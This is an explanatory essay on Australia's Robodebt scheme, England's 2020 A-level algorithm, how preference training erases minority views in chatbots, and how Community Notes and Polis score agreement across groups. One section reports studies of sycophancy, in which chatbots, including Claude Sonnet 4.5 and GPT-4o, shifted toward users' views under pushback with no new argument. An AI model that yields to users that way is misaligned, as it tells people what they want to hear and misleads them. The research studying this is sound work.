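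Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. She correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights. The software averaged her earnings over the whole year, counted A$1,000 as income in each of those fortnights, and calculated that the department had overpaid her. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) explains that the department could then take money out of her current benefits. If she no longer received any, it could send debt collectors or seize her tax refund.

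The scheme began with pilots in 2015 and ran for about four years. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that the method was unlawful, and he did so four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, a royal commission later counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt based on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted one. Those 545 decisions amount to about one for every 700 people who lost money.

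The department didn't appeal against these rulings, but it kept using averaging for everyone else. The first level of the tribunal heard cases in private and didn't publish its decisions, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. An appeal would have gone to a level where decisions were public, and the commission found that not appealing had shielded the government from bad publicity. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that later set up the commission, told Parliament that in more than 500 tribunal cases the department's lawyers never argued that any law supported them (Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

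The department also had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions together. The manager of its appeals branch told the commission that her 400 staff couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, although the staff had other work to do. If the department had labelled every case about averaging, they could have found those cases without reading most of the others.

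A better record might not have been enough, though, because senior officials had other warnings. In 2014, lawyers advised that averaging would not be lawful. An outside law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice in August 2018, but the government neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also examined the government's lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as possible checks on the scheme, and concluded that they "did not or could not" prevent it from continuing.

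A test case finally ended the scheme. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government conceded that it couldn't defend the method. It abandoned the scheme the next morning, 19 November 2019, according to Carney (2020). The outcome was public and concerned a method used on hundreds of thousands of people, so it was much harder to treat as one person's win. The government could have sought such a ruling itself. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that Australia's tax office has long had a formal programme of test cases.

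Compensation took longer. The government settled a class action in November 2020 and sent out payments in September 2022. The commission then uncovered documents about the scheme. According to the claimants' lawyers, the government had withheld these documents, which show that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The claimants appealed against the settlement in September 2024, according to the lawyers' timeline on the blog North Coast Voices. A year later the government offered A$475 million on top of the original A$1.8 billion, iTnews reports.

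The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials tell their seniors about significant tribunal cases, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on social security. It also recommended that the department generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, and that the government consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted every recommendation, at least in principle. But the recommendation for the new body does not mention a power to suspend a system, so the body might find another scheme like Robodebt and still have to persuade a minister to end it.

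Officials can still decline to follow a ruling that has reached them. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating a different set of debts. Two months later the department announced it would proceed on its own reading of the law. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

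### The 2020 A-level grades

In 2020 the UK government cancelled England's A-level exams, which largely determine university places, because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to assess what grade each student would have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. Because teachers tend to be generous and Ofqual wanted grades to mean the same as in other years, its algorithm relied mainly on the school's past results for all but small classes. It then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. A brilliant student at a school that rarely got top grades could be denied one even if her teacher thought she would have earned it.

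Students received their results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of grades, disproportionately at state schools. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the system "robust" and "dependable". Students protested and threatened legal action, and on 17 August the government gave them the grades their teachers had assessed. Those grades were much higher than in a normal year, and universities had to find room for more students.

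### Why one took days and the other took years

Pi and colleagues studied challenges to AI systems, including the A-level case, and identified five influences on the outcome: how clearly people can trace the harm to someone, how visible and united the objectors are, how much the institution would lose by changing, whether anyone can enforce a decision, and how objectors frame the problem. Robodebt isn't among their cases, but the same influences help explain the difference.

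The students all got their results on the same morning, so the press could see the pattern at once. Robodebt letters arrived separately over several years, and the rulings against them stayed private. Publicity alone doesn't explain the difference, because Robodebt continued despite several inquiries by oversight agencies.

How hard it was for each government to stop was probably more important. The government already had the teachers' grades, so it could replace the algorithm's results immediately, and it had to act before universities filled their places. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) describes Robodebt as a budget measure, and ending it meant giving up expected savings and facing refunds. Every month of delay hurt the people with debts much more than it hurt the Australian government.

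The objectors may also have differed in political influence. A-level students had parents, teachers and universities behind them, while people on benefits often faced stigma. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much any one difference mattered. But they suggest that a council will find it easier to suspend its software if it keeps a manual procedure ready.

### Who contests AI systems, and how organisations resist

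Pi and colleagues found four kinds of people and organisations that contest AI systems. Individuals usually complain or sue after a system has harmed them. Public-interest groups help them, or act for a wider population when the harm is too diffuse for one person to prove. Unions and other worker groups use strikes, boycotts and internal dissent. Regulators sometimes join the other groups when their formal powers are too limited. For example, Clearview AI, a US facial-recognition company, has largely avoided paying European fines by arguing that it is outside European jurisdiction.

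People often begin with a bad result and go on to challenge the design of the system or the way an institution uses it. Some object to any use of AI in a particular setting, such as the military, and others oppose the data centres it runs on. Organisations respond in six main ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer. |
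| Playing down the harm | Arkansas officials pointed out that some disabled and elderly people had gained hours of home care, when nearly half of recipients had suffered substantial cuts. |
| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it because it was based in New York. A court disagreed. |
| Defending the system | Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" after a false facial-recognition match led police to arrest a pregnant woman. |
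| Withholding information | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting people's Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret. |
| Conceding a little, or slowly | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the whole system. |

Arkansas's exceptions resemble what happened to the Australians who won at the tribunal. The opposite happened at the chatbot company Character.AI, which restricted children's access after media and regulatory pressure, before any of the families suing it had won a remedy.

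Because Pi and colleagues studied only publicised disputes, their five influences are better treated as hypotheses than as measured causes. They advise documenting harm early, identifying everyone responsible, and arguing about fair procedure as well as accuracy. In Idaho, people who couldn't get the formula argued instead that the state had denied them a meaningful chance to contest their cuts. They sued in 2012, and a 2017 settlement required the state to replace its system. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to supervise it. The state still hadn't finished replacing the system in 2026.

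## How training for agreement erases disagreement, and how to keep it

Disagreement can disappear before a system makes any decisions, because developers usually combine people's judgements into a single answer before training the system on it.

Suppose the invented city sets up a chatbot to explain its housing policy and help residents write to the council. Residents often ask it whether grandparents should count as part of a household. Its developers train it by paying people, called annotators, to compare possible answers. Seventy percent of the annotators prefer answer A, which defends the current rule, and the other 30% prefer answer B, which treats three generations as one household. By the end of training, the chatbot may almost never give answer B, even though nobody decided to suppress it.

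### From many labels to one

Developers often start by asking several annotators to label the same item, for example, to mark whether a letter to the council is a complaint. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes the standard ways of removing disagreement among them: a majority vote, a ruling by an adjudicator, or instructions designed to make annotators agree. All three assume that each item has one correct label. Under a majority vote, if seven of ten annotators call a letter a complaint, the dataset records "complaint", just as it would if all ten had.

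Averages lose information in a different way. If five residents rate a street's safety at 1 out of 5 and five rate it at 5, the average is 3. It would also be 3 if all ten rated the street 3, so a planner who sees only the average has no reason to ask who feels unsafe there.

Developers can also discard the answers of people who don't want to choose. In one of his Montréal projects, Mushkani trained an image generator on participants' comparisons of pictures of public spaces. In 2,100 later comparisons, participants preferred the trained model's picture 33.3% of the time and chose "neutral" 52.4% of the time, which leaves about 14% for the original model. A developer who threw out the neutral answers could report that the trained model won 70% of comparisons. But Mushkani treats a neutral answer as evidence that the picture, or the criterion, doesn't support a clear preference.

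### One score for everybody

For a chatbot, developers usually go on to train a reward model, which gives every possible answer a score. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

To fit a 70–30 split, the gap between the scores has to be

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = \ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85.$$

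This gap preserves only the size of the split. The reward model would learn the same gap if every annotator were undecided and picked A seven times out of ten. The gap also doesn't show how much the 30% who didn't pick A cared.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They imagine a university admissions chatbot whose users are mostly students from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the reward model gives that information a low score. Suppose 20% of users are poor and each gains 10 units from reading about the grant, while each of the others loses 1 unit from boredom. The average gain is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units, but the comparisons show only that 80% preferred something else. Siththaranjan and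 colleagues prove that no method that uses only people's choices between two options can always recover the average benefit.

They also prove that a reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, given enough data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. An option's Borda count here is the average share of people who prefer it to each other option. Suppose the chatbot's developers test three definitions of a household: a narrow one (parents and children), a care-based one (grandparents count if they need care) and a broad one (everyone who lives together). 60% of the annotators rank them narrow, care-based, broad, and the other 40% rank them care-based, broad, narrow.

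| Definition | Share who prefer it to the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60% and 60% | 0.6 |
| Care-based | 40% (to narrow) and 100% (to broad) | 0.7 |
| Broad | 40% (to narrow) and 0% (to care-based) | 0.2 |

The care-based definition wins, even though most annotators prefer the narrow one. A reward model can therefore favour a compromise over the majority's first choice, which may suit a minority well. But the result depends on which options the developers test. Without the broad definition, the narrow one would win by 60 to 40. Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60% who prefer the narrow definition pretended to like the care-based one least, the care-based definition's count would fall to 0.4 and the narrow one would win.

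### How 70% becomes 99.98%

Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, because a chatbot that cares only about the score can drift into nonsense. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine the mathematically best result of this process. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on a reward model.) The chatbot gives answer $y$ with a probability

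$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With a gap of $\ln(7/3)$, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. This is how often the chatbot would then choose A over B:

| Starting share of A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
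|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.6% | 37.7% | 99.81% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 84.5% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 99.998% |

If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give A or B, a penalty of $\beta = 1$ reproduces the annotators' split exactly. Weakening the penalty to 0.1 makes the odds about 4,784 to 1 in favor of A, so the chatbot almost never gives B. With no penalty, even a 51% majority for A would be enough to make the chatbot give A every time.

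The first and last rows show that a strong penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it preserves whatever the starting model favoured. Xiao and colleagues took pairs of answers from two small language models and found that the starting model very often gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. They suspect that the starting model's imbalance is partly because longer answers are less probable. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for training that leaves a minority preference with almost no probability. Stopping training early reduces the problem, but the training objective is still distorted.

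Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model with a reward for variety. In the ideal result, the probability of each response $y$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score, and no longer depends on the starting model. A practical version brought the two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences, by the researchers' own measure. Because the method matches the reward model, it can't restore anything the reward model has already lost.

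### What happens to real models

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three language models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as whether individual choice or the group should come first. They trained the models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions and tested them on new questions. With the simplest training method, in which a model learns to copy example answers, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions early in the first pass through the training data.

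The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model also failed to recognise which answer matched the view it had been asked for. Dierking and colleagues then trained one model further to recognise both views. Its ability to recognise and express them rose from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its default view. A developer may therefore be able to keep a default without losing the alternative. However, the initial training was far more one-sided than that of commercial chatbots, and models could often still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from a list.

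Other kinds of training besides preference training also reduce variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. One version first learned from the written reasoning of only two other models, and that stage removed 62% of the variety in meaning among its answers. Another version learned from broader material and lost 38% at the same stage, but it later lost more than the first version did. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety.

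The loss for the first version was among the steepest on questions where people's values differ, at 78% on one set. Its answers there still contradicted one another, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different views or incoherence. Variety in wording can also hide a loss of variety in meaning. When the same version wrote stories, its vocabulary became more varied while the stories grew more alike. Another language model used as a judge still chose them over the original model's stories more than 97% of the time, which gives developers a reason to accept the loss.

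*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) isolates the effect of preferences more cleanly by training models on the same human-written responses, weighted either equally or by how much people preferred them. Weighting by preference made the models worse at covering the range of human responses in all four settings. Giving extra weight to disliked responses had the same effect, which suggests that any uneven weighting narrows the range and that preferences determine which responses survive.

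Collapse isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and the data, answers can also be too varied, and that further training on examples can correct either too much variety or too little. Developers therefore have to measure variety at each stage against the range of views they want to keep.

### When opinions feed back into the model

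People who use a chatbot may adopt its views, and developers may then train the next version on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this as a group trying to estimate a quantity. Each person has her own evidence and also listens to the chatbot, which has learned from everyone in the group. She treats the chatbot as an independent source, so she counts her own opinion twice. The chatbot then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

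If $n$ people use the chatbot, it gives each of them a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each gives it a weight of $\lambda_2$, the loop feeds on itself when

$$n \lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1.$$

The group eventually finds the right answer if its members give one another's opinions little enough weight, but above a threshold it becomes confident in a wrong one. For 100 people, that threshold is only 0.1, where 1 would mean trusting another person's opinion as much as one's own. The result resembles Sunstein's cascades, except that these people keep collecting good evidence and let one another's opinions outweigh it.

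The model leaves out people who check facts or know where the chatbot's opinions come from. Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played both the chatbot and 100 people. On one question the people began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them held the same view. Real people are probably harder to persuade than the simulated ones.

The best evidence comes from records of real conversations with ChatGPT. The range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts, but in other cases it rose. A new release may also attract different users or encourage different tasks, so the timing alone can't show that the chatbot changed anyone's opinions.

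Giving everyone a personal chatbot wouldn't necessarily help. Qiu and colleagues argue that it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

### The chatbot that agrees with everyone

A chatbot can express every view in the city without showing any of its users that others disagree with them. Suppose it tells a supporter of the household rule that the rule is sensible, and tells a family with grandparents that it is unfair. An auditor reading all its conversations would find both opinions well represented, but neither resident would have heard the other's argument.

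Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and preference training can strengthen it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this to annotators sometimes preferring an answer that accepts a user's false assumption over one that corrects it. The reward model then learns to score agreement highly, and training makes agreement more common whenever agreeable answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. The paper proposes keeping the trained model as close as possible to what the usual training would produce, without letting it become more sycophantic than the starting model.

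That correction is designed for questions with a right answer. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, are more concerned with disputes about values. They propose that a model should do three things:

- acknowledge that the view it expresses is only one of several (scoping)
- point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence (signalling)
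- change its position only for a reason, such as a new argument, and never because the user is annoyed (repair).

They score each reply to a user who pushes back by multiplying three numbers, $S \times G \times R$. $S$ is 1 if the reply does the scoping and 0 if it doesn't, and $G$ is scored the same way for signalling. $R$ is 1 if the model changes its position for a good reason or keeps it and explains why, 0.5 if its reasons are mixed, and 0 if it gives in. A reply that gets 0 on any of the three scores 0 overall.

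Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this on 198 short conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each, a user expressed an opinion, then insisted on it or complained without adding evidence. The model moved towards the user's view 73.2% of the time, and its average score was 0.21. A 2024 version of GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved 81.4% of the time and scored 0.14. Both models held firm more often on factual questions than on personal and professional ones.

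Claude's high rate of changing position is more informative than the share of those changes that annotators judged to be principled. That share was only 18.4%, but the users had offered no new arguments, so Claude had little basis for a principled change. The annotators were also told to count unclear cases as giving in. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the study as an illustration and acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a good reason. For example, a rubric that accepts only published evidence would dismiss a tenant's account of living under the rule.

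The proposal also needs limits. If the mother of newborn twins asks whether the software broke the city's rule, the chatbot should tell her that it did, because inventing an opposing view would only make her appeal harder.

### Is the disagreement just noise?

Some of the disagreements that a majority vote removes are mistakes, made by annotators who got tired, misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's departures from the average opinion are random in the same way for every option, preference training generally ranks the options by their average benefit.

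People often disagree for reasons other than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed about more than 30% of examples. The study attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements purely to error. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), some pairs of people consistently interpreted items similarly and others consistently differed, a pattern that random mistakes wouldn't produce.

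Developers can try to remove annotators' mistakes and keep their real disagreements. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to separate careless labels from differences between groups. On artificial data with known true labels, the method recovered those labels better than traditional ways of combining annotations. Real data is harder because nobody has a list of the true labels. A method of this kind might also treat someone as careless because she disagrees with most people of her own background.

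The simplest safeguard is to store every label, so that the dataset records a 70–30 split instead of just "A". The city should also keep annotators' reasons, and enough about their circumstances to see whether the 30% are mostly people who live with grandparents. It would need their consent and have to protect their privacy. Storing every label lets a later developer combine the judgements differently, for instance with a rule that rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

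### Choosing the jury

A developer can also train a system to predict how each annotator would judge a new example. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) does this with a dataset in which more than 17,000 people rated online comments for toxicity. A moderator decides who should sit on a jury, perhaps giving half the seats to women because women are often targets of harassment. The system fills the seats with simulated annotators who fit the description, predicts their verdicts on a comment and shows how they split. The juries that practitioners designed changed 14% of the classifications.

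That figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new classifications were better. The method's main advantage is that somebody has to choose the jury openly, whereas in a majority vote the jury is whoever happened to label the data. Its main weakness is that it predicts jurors' views instead of asking them. If the city simulated families with grandparents, those families could reasonably object that nobody had spoken to them.

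Other methods keep differences inside the reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes separate reward models for groups of annotators, and others that adapt to individuals. Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. In a test with artificial data, the range was wide exactly where a hidden factor divided people. If the city's developers saw a wide range, they could find out why people disagree about grandparents before training the chatbot to give one answer.

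### Three kinds of pluralism

Developers who want to preserve disagreement have to decide how a chatbot should handle it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents all the reasonable views on a question. (The Overton window is the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable.) Under steerable pluralism, a model adopts a particular view on request. Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population would.

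If a resident asked about grandparents, an Overton chatbot would explain both positions. A steerable one would help a family argue for the broader definition or a neighbour argue against it. A distributional one would give one answer to 70% of the people who asked and the other to 30%. This would suit a researcher simulating a survey, but each resident would hear only one side.

The Overton version is best for residents who want to understand the dispute, although somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Steering helps people who already know what they want to say, including minorities who need a good advocate, but it can easily become sycophancy. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each aim needs its own evidence. For instance, a chatbot whose answers change when a user mentions her religion may be repeating a stereotype about what its followers believe.

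Dierking and colleagues tested a method that lets developers set how often each view should appear. It adds a second penalty to training, which grows as the mix of views moves away from a target. In theory this changes only how often each view appears and leaves the best answers within each view alone. If ordinary training would give a view with probability $p$ and the target is $q$, the result is proportional to

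$$p^{1-\alpha} q^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it). Suppose ordinary training has left answer B with a 0.02% share and the target is 30%. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 sounds like a fair compromise, but B would still appear less than 1% of the time. At 0.9 it would appear about 17% of the time. A developer who claims to balance reward against pluralism should therefore report how often the minority view actually appears.

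In two preliminary tests, the method trained a model towards one side of one value question and brought its mix of views on another closer to the target. In practice, it matches the target across all the relevant questions combined, so a model could meet the target while giving only one side on the grandparents question. The developers also have to choose the target, and if they copy the annotators' 70–30 split, they assume that the annotators resemble the city.

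### When the categories are the problem

All these remedies preserve different answers to a question that somebody else wrote. Some people in Kuo's study opposed ranking altogether. If the city asked them only whether hospital visits or years of residence should count for more, it could store every label, seat them on a jury and reproduce their answers in exact proportion without recording that they opposed ranking.

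Participants in Mushkani's image project suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. A computer needs some reduction of this kind. Mushkani considers it acceptable if the developers document it, keep a record of known alternatives and dissent, and let the people affected challenge it later.

People may also use the same word for different things. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, give the example of early astronomers who put either the Earth or the Sun at the centre, yet made similar predictions about where the planets would appear. Two residents could both rate a street as safe, one because it has police patrols and the other because it doesn't. Oktar and colleagues worry that training a model to agree with people could hide such differences, because if it never expresses disagreement, developers get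 no sign that it represents a concept differently from people.

Tests of cultural knowledge can have the same fault. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 such tests and found that they often treat a country as one culture and one annotator as its representative. A model could pass by learning one national answer to the question about grandparents, even in a country where families argue about it. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that test designers involve communities in the design and record disputes as part of the data. For the city, that would mean letting annotators answer "neither" and explain why, and giving someone the job of rewriting the question when enough of them do.

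## Rules that reward agreement across opposing groups

When most annotators share a view, they can decide a majority vote by themselves. A bridging rule is meant to prevent this by rewarding approval from people who usually disagree with one another. The best-known example is Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only when raters with different viewpoints have found it helpful. Because X releases the ratings and the code, researchers can rerun the system and study the notes it doesn't show.

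### How Community Notes scores a note

X doesn't ask raters about their politics. Its software infers who disagrees with whom from their past ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the basic model, which predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

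- $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to approve of notes.
- $i_u$ is how lenient this rater is compared with others.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line, which roughly corresponds to left and right in politics. Their product is positive when both are on the same side.
- $i_n$ is the approval that remains once the other terms have explained what they can.

The software fits the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings. It also penalises large values (regularisation) so that a few ratings don't have too much influence. The penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on the positions, so the model explains approval by a shared viewpoint where it can.

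X publishes a note when $i_n$ reaches about 0.40, at least five people have rated the note, and $f_n$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that lean heavily to one side. The software also leaves out raters who systematically diverge from the group's consensus, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*.

Suppose 100 people rate a note. Ninety of them are at $f = +1$ and all find it helpful, while the other ten are at $f = -1$ and all reject it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\mu = 0.3$, treat every rater as equally lenient ($i_u = 0$) and ignore the penalties. The model then has to satisfy

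$$1 = 0.3 + i_n + f_n \quad \text{and} \quad 0 = 0.3 + i_n - f_n,$$

which gives $i_n = 0.2$ and $f_n = 0.5$. X would hide the note because 0.2 is well below 0.40, and the note's position also falls just outside the permitted range. Until 2022 X published a note if at least 84% of its raters approved, so this one would have appeared.

More generally, if a share $a$ of one side and a share $b$ of the other approve, then

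$$i_n = \frac{a + b}{2} - 0.3.$$

In this simplified case, a note needs an average approval of 70% across the two sides, however many people each side has. The ten raters therefore count for as much as the ninety. (Under a proportional veto, a group's power to block depends on its size.) If four of the ten approved, the note would just reach 0.40. A note that 75% of each side liked would score 0.45 and appear, although the old majority rule would have hidden it.

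### How Polis combines groups

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, applies a similar idea to people's opinions. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software puts people who vote alike into groups, then multiplies the groups' approval rates to score each statement. This score is called group-informed consensus. If $A_g$ of the $N_g$ voters in group $g$ agree, the score is

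$$\prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}.$$

The added 1 and 2 keep a group with very few votes from producing an extreme result. If all 90 people in one group agree with a statement and all 10 in another reject it, the score is $\frac{91}{92} \times \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.08$. A statement that 80% of each group supports scores about 0.60.

Multiplying approval rates penalizes lopsided support more than averaging them does. Ignoring the small correction, approval of 100% in one group and 40% in the other gives 0.40, while 70% in both gives 0.49. In the simplified Community Notes example, both would have the same $i_n$.

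Polis and X also treat low-scoring statements differently, which matters more to dissenters. A Polis report also shows the statements that divide the groups and how each group voted on them, so readers can find the disagreement. X does not show the public a note that fails to win agreement across opposing groups, although volunteers in the programme can still read it.

In both systems, a minority has this protection only if the software identifies it. The families with grandparents may vote like everyone else on rents, repairs and waiting times. Polis would then split them among larger groups, and a definition of a household that they all reject could still score well.

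### What a minority gains and loses

Even when the software recognises a minority, the minority can only block statements. Suppose the invented city publishes residents' statements about its housing rules only if the statements bridge opposing groups, and uses the simplified scoring above. The families form one side and everyone else the other. "A household means parents and their children" wins support from 90% of the majority and none of the families, so it scores 0.15. "Grandparents belong to the household" wins support from all the families and 20% of the majority, so it scores 0.30. The city publishes neither. The rule the families object to stays in force, and a resident who reads the results might conclude that nobody is arguing about grandparents.

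On X, too, notes on divisive subjects are much less likely to appear. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but only 6.7% of notes about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza.

Most notes never get a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.8 million notes and found that 88.5% still had the status "needs more ratings", meaning X had judged them neither helpful nor unhelpful. That figure overstates disagreement because it includes notes that never received five ratings.

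Notes in small languages are especially likely to have too few raters. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. This suggests that Greek notes were published less often mostly because they had too few raters, not because of the bridging rule.

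On about 69% of posts with more than one note, the volunteers who wrote the notes disagreed about whether the post was misleading. Some volunteers write a note to say that the post needs no note. But X publishes only notes that flag a post as misleading, so a volunteer who thinks a published correction is wrong can't put a reply beside it and can only rate it unhelpful and hope that it disappears.

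### A second kind of disagreement

Two people can vote for the same party and still disagree about whether to trust health agencies or official statistics. X's model places each rater on a single line, so it may treat these two as sharing a viewpoint. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave every rater and note a position on two axes. The first axis separated left from right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions.

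The second axis reduced the error in predicting held-out ratings by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. The second axis also helped to predict how people rated notes about COVID and Ukraine when their positions had been estimated without any notes on those subjects. These results are good evidence for a second kind of disagreement. The evidence that it concerns trust is weaker, because nobody asked the raters what they trusted, and differences between regions or languages may explain part of the disagreement.

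Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. A note could get similar ratings from left and right and still stay hidden because it divided raters in another way.

A two-axis model wouldn't help these notes pass the current rule. Their $i_n$ was low whether the researchers used one axis or two, and some of them may have been less helpful. But the one-axis model loses information about who supported them. It treats a note that people at one end of the second axis liked as a note with rather weak appeal.

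If X added an axis to its publication rule, it would also have to decide what counts as agreement. It would publish fewer notes if it required agreement on both axes and more if it accepted agreement on either, including notes that one political side rejects. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open.

### Busy raters and disappearing notes

A bridging rule can balance two sides without ensuring that the people who rate notes represent them. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters cast 80% of the ratings. The most active raters were also the most politically one-sided. Each can rate a note only once, but they rate far more notes and have more influence on the software's estimates of where everyone stands.

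Nudo and colleagues reran X's code without the ten most active raters, out of about 1.3 million. Of the 152,565 notes that qualified for publication with all raters included, 4,587 (3%) no longer did. The real system is more stable than this simulation, because X normally locks a note's status after two weeks and the researchers removed that limit. Some notes may also have failed to qualify because they had fewer ratings, regardless of the removed raters' views. Even so, ten people should not make that much difference to a system meant to represent broad agreement.

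Notes can also disappear after the public has seen them, because X keeps counting new ratings. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that it later stopped displaying 30.2% of them. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to disappear. The number of ratings rose by 39% as soon as a note appeared. Raters who usually agreed with the note's writer became more supportive, and those who usually disagreed became more hostile.

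When Chuai and colleagues recalculated the scores without the raters who usually disagreed with the writer, the scores of the vanished notes rose more than those of notes that had stayed up. They conclude that ideological or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does. The recalculation only weakly supports this, because leaving out likely opponents tends to raise a note's score, and a bridging rule exists to require those people's agreement. Some of them may have first seen the note when X displayed it, and had a good reason to reject it. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate personal bias, partisan disagreement and organised manipulation.

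### Less partisan, or more cautious?

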